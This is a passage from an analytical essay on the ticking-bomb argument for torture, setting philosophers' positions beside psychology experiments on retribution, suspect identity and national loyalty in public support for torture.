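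The assumption that the torturer is skilled conflicts with the assumption that he acts only once. Someone must have trained him, and he or his teachers must have learned what works by torturing earlier captives. Mayerfeld argues that torturers need bureaucratic backing as well as training, and that a trained group will extend the practice to other situations because of institutional momentum, pressure from colleagues and a wish to use their skills. These empirical predictions could be wrong about a particular service. Still, anyone who wants a competent torturer to be available in an emergency has to explain what he would do at other times.

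Mayerfeld borrows two terms from Shue's later paper, *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), to describe how the story differs from reality. Idealisation adds good features that reality lacks, such as certainty about the captive, while abstraction removes bad ones, such as the torturer's training and the spread of torture to other prisoners.

*Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), by the philosopher of law David Luban, examines the torturer's reluctance. It lists five reasons why people have tortured. Victors have done it for pleasure, rulers to terrorise their subjects or punish crimes, and courts to extract confessions. The fifth reason is to gather intelligence that will prevent future harm. Liberals, by which Luban means anyone who believes in limited government and individual rights, reject the first four as forms of tyranny but can imagine accepting the fifth. It lets them think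 of torture as the last resort of decent people who hate what they have to do, "kindly torturers rather than tyrants" in Luban's phrase. Luban calls this view a dangerous delusion.

Walzer's politician closely resembles the decent person Luban describes, except that Walzer never excuses him. His guilt may be a sign that he is a good man, but it doesn't make the captive any more likely to be the right man. If two ministers rely on the same poor intelligence, the one who agonises over the order will have just as many innocent people tortured as the one who signs it without hesitation, unless the agonising leads him to check the evidence. The ANC's interrogators also thought they were saving lives, and a good motive can even make an interrogator harder to stop.

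Luban's other complaint is that people use the story to present torture as an emergency exception, get the reader's agreement, and then use that agreement to justify permanent practices and procedures. This is part of what he means when he says that ticking bomb stories rest on assumptions amounting to "intellectual fraud". A philosopher who only makes a claim about the emergency described has not committed this fraud.

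### When a general tells the story

Scheppele gives an example of the story being used by someone very unlike Luban's liberals. General Albano Harguindeguy was one of the chief perpetrators of Argentina's "dirty war", in which the military regime of 1976 to 1983 abducted, tortured and killed thousands of people. He asked his audience to suppose that a terrorist had put a bomb in an apartment building that would explode in ten or twenty minutes, killing the 200 Argentines who lived there. He then asked whether torture was not justifiable to find out where the bomb was. Scheppele takes the story from Frank Graziano's book *Divine Violence* (1992) and gives it only part of a footnote. It is evidence of how one leading figure defended the regime's torture, but not of what the regime's interrogators asked their prisoners.

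The general's story is much like Walzer's. The bomb is in the same sort of building, and the threat is at least as urgent. If we treat both stories as hypotheticals and add the same stipulations to each, we should judge them the same way. A reader who accepts torture in Levin's Manhattan case but rejects it in the general's Argentine case, only because a general is telling the story, has made a mistake about the hypothetical.

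But the general was also defending what his regime had done to actual prisoners. Walzer can stipulate that the rebel leader probably knows where the bombs are, because the rebel leader exists only in his essay. The general's listeners have to take his word that the prisoners resembled the terrorist in his story, and he has a strong reason to mislead them. It makes sense to distrust him, and to distrust him more than an outsider who had investigated the prisons and reported the same thing.

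The twenty-minute deadline in his story weakens the defence further, because it could justify at most twenty minutes of torture. Many of the regime's captives spent weeks or months in secret detention centres, and such a bomb could not explain what happened to a prisoner in his second week. The story also gives the nationality of the people in the building but not the terrorist's, so a listener could easily picture a nation defending itself against outsiders. Most of the people the regime tortured were Argentines too.

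Officials of democratic governments have told the story as well. Tom Ridge, the outgoing US Secretary of Homeland Security, told the BBC in 2005 that torture "could happen" under an extreme threat such as a nuclear bomb, although he insisted that the United States did not condone torture to extract information from terrorists. According to Mayerfeld, the ticking bomb argument also helped to justify torture by the French army in Algeria and by Israeli security forces in the Occupied Territories. A reader may have good reasons to trust one of these governments more than Argentina's generals, such as independent courts or newspapers that expose abuses. Those reasons are much weaker if the interrogation takes place in a secret prison that neither judges nor reporters can visit.

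### A calculation with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows the effect of trust. Suppose a bomb will kill 100 people unless the right captive gives up his information in time, which would save them all. A reader believes that a service she trusts would have the right captive with probability 0.9, and that he would talk in time with probability 0.5. She would therefore expect torture by this service to save 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 lives on average. For a service she distrusts, she puts both probabilities at 0.2, which gives 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 lives.

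| | Trusted service | Distrusted service |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it has the right captive | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the right captive talks in time | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lives saved on average, per emergency | 45 | 4 |
| Wrong people tortured in 100 emergencies | 10 | 80 |
| Lives saved for each wrong person tortured | 450 | 5 |

The trusted service tortures the right person nine times in ten, and the distrusted service does so one time in five. A reader who approves of torture only when it saves at least ten lives on average will therefore accept it from the trusted service and reject it from the distrusted one, while applying the same standard to both.

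If a larger bomb would kill 250 people, the distrusted service also saves ten lives on average and passes the same test. If the bomb would kill two million, as a nuclear bomb in Paris might, the distrusted service saves 80,000 on average. With a bomb that size, someone who cares only about the average number of lives saved would have to approve of torture by almost anyone, Harguindeguy's men included. This is one way in which the nuclear versions differ from Walzer's, where a few apartment buildings are at risk and the reliability of the interrogators can decide the matter.

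Allhoff stipulates that the officers have the right captive and that he will certainly talk. Both probabilities are therefore 1, so everyone is saved whichever service does the torturing.

People with other moral views will look at other rows of the table. Mayerfeld would reject both services, because he thinks even ten wrong people tortured in a hundred emergencies is too many, however large the bomb. On McMahan's theory, the right captive may be liable to torture but the wrong one is not, so the risk to wrong captives needs a separate justification.

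The table also makes both services look better than they should, because it assumes that torturing the wrong person saves nobody but causes no deaths. A man who knows nothing may name an address to make the pain stop, and the bomb squad will then go to the wrong building. False information can also do harm on a much larger scale. Mayerfeld says the Bush administration helped justify the Iraq war with information extracted under torture that turned out to be false.

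### Allhoff's and McMahan's replies

Allhoff's post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre concedes most of what the critics say about reality. He lists the certainties the case assumes, and adds that it leaves out the institutional harms of torture and the risk that torture will spread. But he thinks it is wrong to object that the real world isn't like that, because the question is whether torture is permissible in the imagined case, and someone who substitutes a more realistic case is answering a different question.

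Allhoff's 2005 paper, *A Defense of Torture*, supports this by claiming only that the six certainties are jointly sufficient for torture to be permissible, not that they are necessary. It is therefore a fallacy to argue that real interrogators never have such certainty and so may never torture. Allhoff also accepts that if one of the conditions fails, a defender of torture cannot use the case to settle whether torture is permissible.

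He also compares the ticking bomb to the well-known case in which a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. That case gives people a reason to reject consequentialism whether or not any surgeon has ever faced the choice. The comparison is fair, since an absolutist who uses the surgeon case against consequentialists cannot dismiss the ticking bomb merely because it is imaginary.

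Another of his arguments is much weaker. He says that every state of affairs is, strictly speaking, infinitely unlikely because it could have failed to come about in infinitely many ways, so critics cannot object that ticking bombs are improbable. By that reasoning, rain tomorrow would be no more likely than an earthquake. The argument might not matter in pure theory, but a government deciding whether to train interrogators needs to know how likely the emergency is.

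Allhoff says the intuition about the bomb would not by itself license the "stress and duress" tactics at Guantánamo, the US detention camp in Cuba. But he claims more in his abstract, where he writes that the paper "paves the way for the justification of torture in the real world" by eliminating theories, such as Kant's, that forbid it. These statements can both be true if refuting those theories is only a first step. The remaining steps would have to deal with actual interrogators, as the critics asked.

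McMahan defends the use of hypothetical cases in general, because they can remove the distracting details of real events so that we respond only to the factor we want to test. To test whether intentions matter, for example, a philosopher can invent two agents who make the same movements with the same results, where one intends the harm and the other only foresees it. McMahan thinks the ticking bomb case is the same kind of example as thousands of others in philosophy, and more realistic than most.

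His example about intentions works because it compares two cases that differ in only one respect. The ticking bomb is usually a single case. If a reader approves of the torture, we can't tell from her verdict whether she is responding to the number of lives, the captive's guilt or the lack of any alternative. McMahan himself says that the thousands of potential victims mislead people into thinking the size of the harm justifies the torture, when he believes the captive's liability does, so he prefers his own version, in which only one victim needs saving. As with the jailer, isolating the effect of the torturer would take two versions that differ only in who does the torturing.

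The philosopher Mark Rigstad takes a middle position in *Putting the War Back in Just War Theory* (2017). He accepts that an imaginary case can be a legitimate counterexample to an absolute rule, but worries that stories with perfect knowledge and only two options make people too confident in their intuitions. He also draws on the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's argument that we can apply the verdict on an imaginary case to a real one only if the two are alike in every way that matters morally. To judge that, we must already understand the real case. Before applying Allhoff's verdict to an actual service, we would have to find out how often it arrests the wrong people, how it trains its interrogators and who supervises them. But by then we would know most of what we needed to judge the service directly.

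The ticking bomb case challenges some kinds of absolutism more than others. Mayerfeld distinguishes three groups: people who think torture is wrong in every possible world, people who think it is always wrong in this one, and people who rule it out only in cases that could realistically arise. Allhoff's version is a strong challenge to the first group. They cannot object to how the case describes the torturer, because their view is supposed to hold however good he is. They have to reject the intuition that torture is permissible in the case, or accept that millions should die. The other two groups can agree with Allhoff about his imaginary officers and still oppose torture by any real service.

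In Walzer's original case, a politician orders torture although he believes it is always wrong. Walzer thinks he is right to give the order and guilty because he gave it. Someone who agrees with Walzer rejects the rule that one must never torture, but still believes that torture always wrongs the captive. The later versions exclude this answer because they are only about whether torture is permissible.

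As Allhoff's point about sufficient conditions makes clear, showing that the ideal torturer doesn't exist does not show that every less-than-ideal one acts wrongly. Critics still have to argue, as Mayerfeld does, that the risk to innocent people is too high. But defenders of actual torture have more left to prove. Levin saw that he needed a claim about the real world, and wrote that situations like the ones he imagined were "moving from the realm of imagination to fact". Twenty-six years later, Mayerfeld said there was still no verified report of torture in a genuine ticking bomb case. McMahan, who thinks the torture in the story can be permissible, also says it is hard to find real cases in which torturing a known wrongdoer prevented a grave wrong for which he would have been responsible.

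## The ticking bomb story put to ordinary people

Philosophers disagree about whether we can learn anything about real torture from a verdict on an idealised ticking bomb case. Outside philosophy, some people who cite the story also claim that most of the public accepts torture in such a case. Researchers can test this claim by varying the details of the story they give to ordinary readers.

### Changing the stipulations

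Spino and Cummins (2014), in *The Ticking Time Bomb*, asked hundreds of people online how acceptable and appropriate it would be to torture a suspect in different versions of the ticking bomb story. Jarrett (2014), in *People's support for torture in "ticking time bomb scenarios"*, describes four of the changes they made to the story.

| What the story told readers | Support for torture | What a reader who only wanted to find the bomb would do |
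|---|---|---|
| Torture probably won't work | fell | support it less |
| Other ways to interrogate the suspect are available | fell | support it less |
| The suspect is a terrorist | rose | support it more only if he now seems likelier to know where the bomb is |
| The suspect planted the bomb | rose | support it more only if he now seems likelier to know where the bomb is |

These falls in support are what one would expect if many people accept torture as a last resort that works, which is how the usual story presents it. Spino and Cummins call the assumptions behind this support "highly unrealistic" and doubt that the story can be used to argue for legalising torture. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on public approval, but it doesn't undermine Allhoff's claim, which is only that torture is permissible when all six of his conditions hold.

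Support for torture may fall more when people are told more bluntly that it doesn't work. In one of the surveys in *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture*, 76% of American adults supported depriving a suspect of sleep to make him share what he knew about a coming attack. Another group also read that he would probably reveal nothing new but could help the CIA confirm its suspicions, and 74% of them supported it. But in this version the interrogation could still be useful to the CIA, and 67% of the people surveyed believed that torture works at least some of the time. Support was lower, at 60%, among people told that the interrogation might last a month.

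The rises are harder to explain. Spino and Cummins concluded that people were partly endorsing torture as retribution. Readers may have expected a man who planted a bomb to know where it was, but Spino and Cummins found that this expectation did not account for the extra support for torturing him.

McMahan's theory of liability suggests another possibility. A reader might think that the bomber is liable to be tortured but that a bystander who overheard the plan is not. She would then be more willing to torture the bomber even if she had no wish to see him suffer. To distinguish her from someone who wants revenge, a researcher needs to ask about a captive whose guilt is unrelated to the present threat, or one whose torture could not prevent it.

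### The goatherd and his past

The social psychologists Avani Sood and Kevin Carlsmith had already used a captive of this kind. In *Torture's attraction is not information -- it's retribution*, Carlsmith (2008) says they surveyed about 1,000 people broadly representative of the United States. Participants read about Ahmad Farid, a fictional 26-year-old Afghan. He was living off a small herd of goats when American and coalition forces detained him in 2007 on suspicion of terrorism.

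Some participants learned that Farid had only ever been a goatherd, others that years earlier he had belonged to the insurgency and killed members of the coalition force. The researchers separately varied the chance that he had useful information, from 0% to 95%. They then asked whether he should be punished, whether he should be interrogated, and how harshly, on a scale from mild questioning through physical deprivation to waterboarding.

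If the interrogation is meant to get information, the harshness people recommend should depend heavily on the chance that Farid has any, since at 0% there is none to get. His past should matter only as a clue to what he knows, and the story already includes the chance that he knows something. Someone who wants to punish him will instead pay close attention to the killings and little to the percentage.

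Carlsmith reports that the participants behaved much more like punishers. Their willingness to torture was closely related to what Farid had done and "largely independent" of whether he knew anything. Sood and Carlsmith (2009), in *The fine line between interrogation and retribution*, also found that people's view of Farid's moral status statistically accounted for the effect of what he had done, while their view of how effective the interrogation would be did not.

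This is better evidence of retribution than the bomber's case, because liability can't easily explain it. Farid's killings years ago don't make him responsible for the threat the interrogators now fear, and hurting a man who knows nothing does not avert it. A reader who still wants him treated more harshly seems to think he deserves it.

Even so, Carlsmith overstates the result when he calls torture and punishment "largely interchangeable" in people's minds. Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.65, so differences in people's wish to punish account for only about 42% (0.65 squared) of the variation in their support for torture. Some of the correlation also comes from the design, since a reader who learns that Farid is a killer is likely to give higher ratings on both questions.

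The chance of getting information probably matters too. Callaghan and Hansen (2016), in *Cuing moral transcendence reduces support for torture*, describe the same experiment as showing that a better chance of information raised support, though by substantially less than guilt did. A 2004 American poll, cited in *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture*, also found more support when there was a strong chance that the detainee had crucial information than when the chance was modest.

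Callaghan and Hansen then tested the two motives against each other. Their 401 participants were students, online volunteers and people queuing for theatre tickets. Each participant judged which of 16 coercive techniques were appropriate for two detainees. Malik was not violent but probably knew about a planned attack, while Farid had a violent history and probably knew nothing useful. On average, participants approved about 2.5 techniques (15.8%) for Farid and 2.2 (13.7%) for Malik. The difference is small, but someone who wanted information would have been harsher with Malik.

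The wish to punish may influence people's judgements of torture more in some circumstances than in others. Before reading about the detainees, some participants considered how to treat an unwanted suitor, and others considered whether to help rescue Jewish children from the Nazis at great personal risk. The rescue group accepted fewer techniques for both detainees. Their wish to punish was also less strongly correlated with the number of techniques they accepted (0.33, against 0.57 in the suitor group).

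Other research gives more weight to whether torture works. *When Beliefs Lead to (Im)Moral Action* reports that people talk about effectiveness more when they discuss torture than when they discuss other kinds of harm, and that believing torture effective strongly predicts favouring it. Carlsmith, however, argues that people have little insight into their own reasons and will say they care about results when they really care about what the captive deserves. On that view, people might approve of torture first and adopt the belief afterwards to justify it. But that can't explain why support fell when Spino and Cummins told people that torture was unlikely to work. Most likely people want both a guilty captive and a useful result, and often assume they have both.

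### The suspect's religion

A captive's religion, as well as their guilt, might affect people's judgement. James Piazza, who studies terrorism, tested whether Americans would accept harsher treatment of Muslim suspects. Just Security's *Muslim Terrorism Suspects and Public Support for Harsh Interrogation and Detention* describes the experiment, which he ran with 1,135 adults in December 2011. They read an invented news story about the arrest of two terrorism suspects in a Chicago suburb. In the story, an FBI official says the pair were planning attacks on popular holiday sites.

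The five versions of the story differed only in the suspects' identity. The suspects had stereotypically Muslim or Arabic names, belonged to an Islamic terrorist movement, had Anglo-American names, belonged to a right-wing domestic movement, or were given no identity. Piazza then combined the two Muslim versions and compared them with the two non-Muslim ones.

| Treatment that respondents supported | Muslim suspects | Non-Muslim suspects |
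|---|---|---|
| Any of the harsh interrogation methods | 68% | 68.5% |
| Preventing sleep | 48.0% | 46.5% |
| Electric shocks | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| Simulated drowning | 19.9% | 17.7% |
| Punching or kicking | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| Trial before a military commission | 45.5% | 40.5% |
| Indefinite detention without charge | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| No access to a lawyer | 22.2% | 16.1% |

Religion made a significant difference to support for all three kinds of detention and trial, but not to support for interrogation. The top row is a poor measure of support for torture, because the methods it covers include yelling. Piazza used a loose test of significance, accepting results that chance alone would produce up to one time in ten.

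The interrogation results don't rule out an effect of the suspect's religion. Support for nine of the ten methods Piazza asked about was slightly higher when the suspect was Muslim. If the groups were about equal in size, each side of the comparison had around 450 people, and a real difference of two or three points would be hard to tell from chance. A large effect is unlikely, though, at least in this story. OpenGlobalRights' *Is public opinion an effective constraint on torture?* reports that a detainee's name mattered in a different experiment, where the man had only been stopped for a traffic violation.

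Piazza suspects that people did not treat the suspects differently because politicians such as Senator John McCain had publicly condemned torture and federal law banned it. That may be so, but the story itself suggests a simpler explanation. Both pairs of suspects were planning attacks, according to the FBI. If people judge captives mostly by what they have done, religion will make little difference when the crime is the same. The traffic stop story left readers much more room to guess what sort of man the driver was.

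There is also some sign that people favour their ingroup. Piazza (2014), in *Terrorist Suspect Religious Identity and Public Support for Harsh Interrogation and Detention Practices*, found people significantly less willing to impose the extraordinary forms of detention on right-wing domestic suspects, and interpreted this as leniency towards members of their own group. This leniency is towards the captive, so someone who shows it may have no particular loyalty to the FBI.

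### The captive or the torturer

These experiments suggest a rival explanation for the earlier cases in this debate. Readers may excuse the beating of McMahan's jailer because he is a jailer and a torturer. If so, they would excuse it whoever beat him. When people condemn a foreign service and excuse their own, they may be assuming that the foreign service tortures dissidents and their own tortures terrorists.

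The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not show that the captive matters more than the torturer, because they did not vary the torturer. American and coalition forces held Farid in every version, and in Piazza's study the FBI arrested both the Muslims and the right-wing extremists.

The description of Farid's past has a similar problem. The people he killed belonged to the coalition, so an American reader learns both that he is a killer and that he is an enemy. To separate the two, the researchers would have to tell some readers that Farid had killed other Afghans for reasons unconnected with the war. Sood and Carlsmith (2012), in *Aggressive Interrogation and Retributive Justice*, did run a second study on the detainee's nationality and his distance from the reader, and found that under some conditions these affected judgements of both his morality and his interrogation.

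Beliefs about the detainee may also depend on the torturer. In Pacific Standard's *For Some, Might Torture Be Its Own Reward?*, Carlsmith says that supporters of harsh interrogation assume the detainee has done something terrible, whereas opponents allow that he may be innocent. A reader who has never met the detainee may well base her assumption on the reputation of the people who caught him. If she trusts them, she will think him guilty, and her judgement of the torture will then appear to depend only on his guilt.

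Torture can make its victim look guilty. Harvard Magazine's *Torturers think victims expressing pain are guilty* (2010) describes an experiment in which people listened to a woman under suspicion while she endured painfully cold water. She never confessed. Some participants heard her stay calm, while others heard her hiss after ten seconds and say after a minute that she did not know how much more she could take. Participants close to the torture thought her more likely to be guilty when they heard her in pain, while those further removed took her pain as a sign of innocence. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who ran the experiment, think that people close to the torture need to justify their part in it.

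To separate the captive's effect on readers' judgements from the torturer's, a researcher would have to vary both in the same experiment. The captive could come from a third country, so that he is neither the reader's compatriot nor a citizen of the torturers' state. In half the stories the reader's own service would torture him, and in half a foreign service would. In each half, some readers would learn that he planted the bomb and others that he only overheard where it was. Both captives would know the location equally well, so any difference in how readers judged the two cases couldn't be due to what the captive knew.

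If only the captive matters, readers will be harsher towards the bomber by the same amount whichever service holds him. If the torturer matters too, they will judge the same captive's treatment differently depending on the service. The researcher could then test whether trust plays a part, as with the jailer, by settling the facts for only some readers, for instance by telling them that an independent inquiry has confirmed the captive's role and knowledge.

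An experiment like this needs many participants. With two factors and equal groups, the estimate of how much one factor changes the effect of the other has twice the standard error of the estimate for either factor alone, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. The experiment also needs a question about what participants believe, because someone who distrusts a foreign service may also distrust an inquiry into it and still think the captive is probably innocent.

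### Whether readers believe what the story tells them

The best evidence that people do this comes from research on other moral dilemmas, mostly ones in which killing one person would save five. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, gave people one of two stories. In one, the reader is driving a truck and can either hit a passer-by or knock a car carrying five people off a cliff. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the reader pushes an innocent man off a cliff. The second experiment, with 401 people, stated who would live and who would die after each choice.

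Readers did not accept this. Shou and Song asked them for the probability of each outcome, and the averages were well below 100%. The regression results imply that readers gave the five people in the car about a 74% chance of surviving if the truck hit the passer-by, but gave the hostages only about a 40% chance if James went over the cliff. The story said the hostages would live, but presumably many readers didn't trust a gangster to keep his word.

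These doubts change what a person who only counts lives ought to choose. If James is pushed, the five hostages have a 40% chance of surviving, which gives an average of 5 × 0.40 = 2 survivors. James has about a 14% chance, which raises the average to 2.14. The same calculation for each choice gives the following.

| | Car | Hostages |
|---|---|---|
| Average survivors if the reader kills the one person | 3.9 | 2.1 |
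| Average survivors if the reader does not | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Readers who called killing the morally better choice, when given two options | 70–77% | 39–43% |

By the readers' own estimates, pushing James saves hardly anyone. Counting lives would therefore give a reader no clear reason to push him, so her refusal may not mean that she is following a rule against killing.

Shou and Song conclude more cautiously that doubt influences moral choices without fully explaining them. They infer this from their calculation that almost everyone's estimates favoured killing, even among people who refused. However, their formula subtracts the chance that a threatened person survives anyway, when a count of survivors should add it, so refusing looks worse than it is. Their conclusion may still be right, since we can infer little about any individual reader from averages, but this calculation is weak support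 for it.

People might also have invented their doubts to justify a choice they had already made. To test this, Shou and Song asked some readers to estimate the probabilities before choosing. They gave others a third option in which nobody died, so that most of them had no need to justify killing or refusing to kill. The estimates hardly changed.

Another experiment suggests that the wording is partly responsible. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) put 18 common dilemmas to 84 people. The stories said that five people "will" survive if the reader kills one person, but readers treated the five's survival as certain in only 13.6% of their answers. They believed the bad outcome more often, treating the one person's death as certain in 37.8%.

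The researchers then gave 272 other people dilemmas in which the outcomes either "will" happen or have a "100% chance" of happening. More people accepted killing when they saw the number. In the footbridge case, where the reader can push a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it, acceptance was 35.5% with "will" and 43.3% with "100%". People often use "will" to make a prediction, and a reader who takes it that way is not making much of a mistake by treating the two phrases differently, though an author who thinks they mean the same would call this a framing effect.

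*Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 people. Even when participants were told explicitly that an action would have a particular result, they substituted their own estimates of how likely that result was, and those estimates influenced their moral judgements.

Doubt about the story can also affect a judgement without entering a calculation. *When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019) reports that people make more rule-based judgements when a dilemma is implausible. One of the two explanations it considers is that readers react against a story that seems to force their choice. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, suggests that people who are unsure of the outcome may fall back on a rule because it reduces their uncertainty. In that case the rule does guide their judgement, but they might set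 it aside if they believed the story.

### Doubt behind a refusal and trust behind an approval

Suppose survey respondents read a ticking bomb story in which torture will make the captive reveal where the bomb is. One respondent rejects torture because he thinks it is always wrong. Another rejects it because she expects the captive to lie, even though the story rules that out. If the survey asks only a yes-or-no question, both count as absolutists, although the second might accept torture if she thought it would work.

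Follow-up questions in *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* suggest that most people who reject torture in the ticking bomb story might accept it if the facts were different. In its second survey, 24% of 1,116 adults rejected sleep deprivation in the basic story. Asked which of four further facts was most likely to change their minds, 40% of these opponents, or about a tenth of everyone surveyed, chose none of them. Another 29% of the opponents said they might accept sleep deprivation if the suspect had precise information about the time and place of the attack. People's answers about what would change their minds are not very reliable, and absolute opposition may be more common when the method is worse than sleep deprivation.

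Approval can also depend on facts about the suspect. Among people who still supported the interrogation after learning that it might last a month, 49% said they would be most likely to turn against it if they found out that the suspect was not a terrorist, while 22% chose finding out that he had only vague information. The story described him only as a suspect detained by the CIA who had some information about an attack, which could be true of a frightened cousin of the bomber. Many supporters had evidently assumed that he was a terrorist.

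Retribution could explain their answer, since a man who is not a terrorist doesn't deserve to suffer for being one, and so could liability. Either way, these supporters needed to believe something about the suspect that only the CIA could know. Someone who says yes for this reason is partly trusting the CIA not to hold the wrong people, and she might say no if a service she distrusted had arrested the same man.

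## The same torture by one's own country or by another

In two studies in *Social identity and perceptions of torture* (Tarrant, Branscombe and colleagues, 2012), British and American participants read a news report about the torture of a terrorist suspect. The researchers led some to believe that their own country's security services had carried out the torture, and others that another country's had. Participants described the torture as more morally justified when they believed their own country's services were responsible.

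Shankar Vedantam's *What Is Torture?*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, adds that British volunteers made excuses for British operatives and American volunteers for American ones. The result therefore can't be due only to something peculiar to one service, such as the CIA's reputation after 2001. Nor does it show that participants approved of torture by their own side, since a person can find one act easier to justify than another and still condemn both.

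In Tarrant and colleagues' first study, participants felt less empathy for the suspect when their own country's services had tortured him, which helped explain why they judged the torture less harshly. In the second study, participants who judged the torture less harshly also tended to blame the suspect more and to see the torturers as typical of their nation.

Invented numbers can show what "account for" means here. Suppose that people who read about their own services score half a point lower on empathy and rate the torture as half a point more justified. Suppose also that, among people who read the same report, those who score one point lower on empathy rate the torture as 0.6 points more justified on average. Empathy then accounts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points of the half-point difference in justification, leaving 0.2 points unexplained. Psychologists call this a mediation analysis.

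Because the researchers controlled which report each participant read, they can conclude that the torturers' nationality caused the drop in empathy. The link between empathy and justification is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control how much empathy participants felt. Some participants may have first decided that the torture was justified and then stopped feeling sorry for the victim.

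The finding about typical torturers is a little surprising, because someone who wants to protect her country's good name could call the torturers a few rogues and condemn them. But if she sees them as typical of the nation, condemning them comes close to condemning the nation, and she can avoid that by finding the torture justified. Or she may have thought the torture was right from the start, and so have no reason to disown the torturers.

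There seems to be no published replication of these two studies, although other researchers have found similar favouritism with different stories.

### Whether trust could explain the result

The lower empathy and greater blame could reflect trust as well as loyalty. The news report was about a terrorist *suspect*, and a reader who trusts her own country's service to check its facts will think he is more likely to be guilty, so she will blame him more and feel less empathy for him.

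Researchers could measure how much of the difference this explains by asking each reader how likely the suspect is to be guilty. Suppose a reader would rate the torture's justification at 4 out of 7 if she were sure the suspect was guilty, and at 1 if she were sure he was innocent. If she thinks he is guilty with probability *p*, and weights the two ratings by their probabilities, her rating will be 1 + 3*p*. If *p* is 0.8 when her own country's service tortures him and 0.6 when a foreign one does, her ratings will be 3.4 and 2.8. Her greater trust in her own service to pick the right suspect would then explain a gap of 0.6 points. If the actual gap were 1 point, something else would have to explain the other 0.4, perhaps loyalty or trust that her service would use no more force than it needed.

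Tarrant and colleagues report empathy, blame and typicality, but no such estimate of guilt, so their results cannot separate trust from loyalty.

People in both countries favoured their own services, which counts against trust as the explanation. If the British services were more careful than the American ones, well-informed readers in both countries should trust the British more. British and American readers can't both be right that their own service is more careful, but both might be reasonable. A British reader probably knows more about the courts and newspapers that watch British agents than about their American counterparts, and it is sensible to be warier of a service one knows less about. Testing this would require readers from a third country, such as Canada. If Canadians judged torture by the two services alike, that would suggest that neither has a clearly better reputation among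 outsiders, and that something besides reputation led British and American readers to favour their own.

People can also trust a security service while believing that it tortures. YouGov's *People in Britain divided over use of torture*, from December 2014, reports that half of those surveyed thought no circumstances could justify torture by the British security services, while people overwhelmingly believed that British intelligence had used it. Britons who excuse their own services probably know that those services have used torture, and may think that they torture only people who deserve it.

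Branscombe told Vedantam that people change their criteria for how severe a harm is when their own group has done it, a kind of favouritism that is harder to defend as trust. They may deny that the treatment was torture, or say that it did little damage, before they try to justify it. Vedantam's example is someone who says that a prisoner kept awake for three or four days can sleep it off afterwards. A reader can reasonably trust her own country's agents to use milder methods than other countries' agents. But if she knows that both used the same method for the same length of time, that trust gives her no reason to think it hurt less when her own country did it.

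### American or Iraqi soldiers in the same prison

An earlier experiment used a measure that separates loyalty from trust somewhat better. In *Ingroup Glorification, Moral Disengagement, and Justice in the Context of Collective Violence*, Leidner, Castano and colleagues (2010) recruited Americans online and had them read a newspaper article about four cases of torture in a prison near Baghdad. The soldiers in the article had used water torture, beatings and stress positions on Iraqi civilians, all of whom died. The cases came from confirmed abuses by US personnel, with the names changed. Half the participants read that the soldiers were American and half that they were Iraqi, and the text was otherwise identical.

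Seven questions then measured how strongly participants wanted justice, such as whether the army should dismiss the soldiers and whether the victims' families should receive compensation. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.76 when the soldiers were American. The average for all 306 participants was 5.25, so if the two groups were about the same size, those who read about Iraqi soldiers averaged roughly 5.7. Nationality accounted for about 14% of the variation in the answers, which is a lot for a change of a few words. The average for American soldiers was still above the middle of the scale, so on the whole these Americans did want justice for what their own soldiers had done.

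The researchers also distinguished two ways of being loyal to a country. People who are attached to their country feel it is an important part of who they are. People who glorify it think it is better than other countries, and may agree with statements such as "It is disloyal for Americans to criticize the U.S." Across three studies in the United States and Britain, the more people glorified their country, the less justice they wanted, but only when their own side had committed the abuse. Attachment didn't have this effect.

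Participants also rated how strongly the dead prisoners' relatives had felt each of 13 emotions, including anguish, fear and sorrow, at the news. People who glorified their country tended to think the relatives had suffered less, which helped explain why they wanted less justice from their own side. Trust in the soldiers can't easily account for this. An American might trust American soldiers to have arrested the right men, but a guilty man's mother would grieve too. Estimates of her grief should hardly depend on who killed him, unless the participant is looking for a way to make the killing seem less bad.

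The researchers also tested dehumanisation as an explanation, but their measure of it is less convincing. Participants rated how civilised Iraqis were compared with other populations. In one version of the article the torturers were Iraqis too, so a reader could give Iraqis a low rating because of what the soldiers had done rather than because she thought less of the victims. The victims' relationship to the soldiers also differed between versions, since American soldiers were torturing foreigners under occupation and Iraqi soldiers were torturing their own people. Some readers may think one of these is worse.

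Other experiments change the victim's nationality along with the torturer's. *Close or Distant Past?* describes an experiment in which Americans read about a secret prison on the border between Afghanistan and Iran. In one version American soldiers tortured Iranian civilians, and in the other Iranian soldiers tortured American civilians. *Stepping into Perpetrators’ Shoes* describes a similar design with Israeli participants, who read about crimes in the 1973 war by Israeli soldiers against Syrian civilians or by Syrian soldiers against Israeli civilians. These designs suit research on how nations respond to doing wrong and to suffering it, but they cannot separate the effect of the torturer's nationality from that of the victim's.

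In *When We Torture*, Castano and Leidner summarise three further experiments on how Americans respond to arguments against torture by their own country. Participants wanted more redress after moral arguments, such as that torture violates human rights, than after practical ones, such as that torture doesn't work. The moral arguments had this effect on people who were strongly attached to their country and glorified it, and such people are usually the most defensive about its wrongdoing. If they had excused their country's torturers mainly because they trusted them to get results, the practical arguments should have worked at least as well. This is only mild evidence against that explanation, though, because people who trust their interrogators completely can still be persuaded that torture violates rights.

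People may excuse torture by their own soldiers for reasons other than loyalty or trust. In *What does it mean to be human?* (2011), 83 British participants considered the torture of Iraqi prisoners by British soldiers. When participants had a malevolent image of humanity in mind, thinking of people as members of one human race made them feel less guilty and justify the torture more. Someone who excuses soldiers on the grounds that all human beings are cruel would have to excuse the enemy too.

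### Remembering the torturer's reasons

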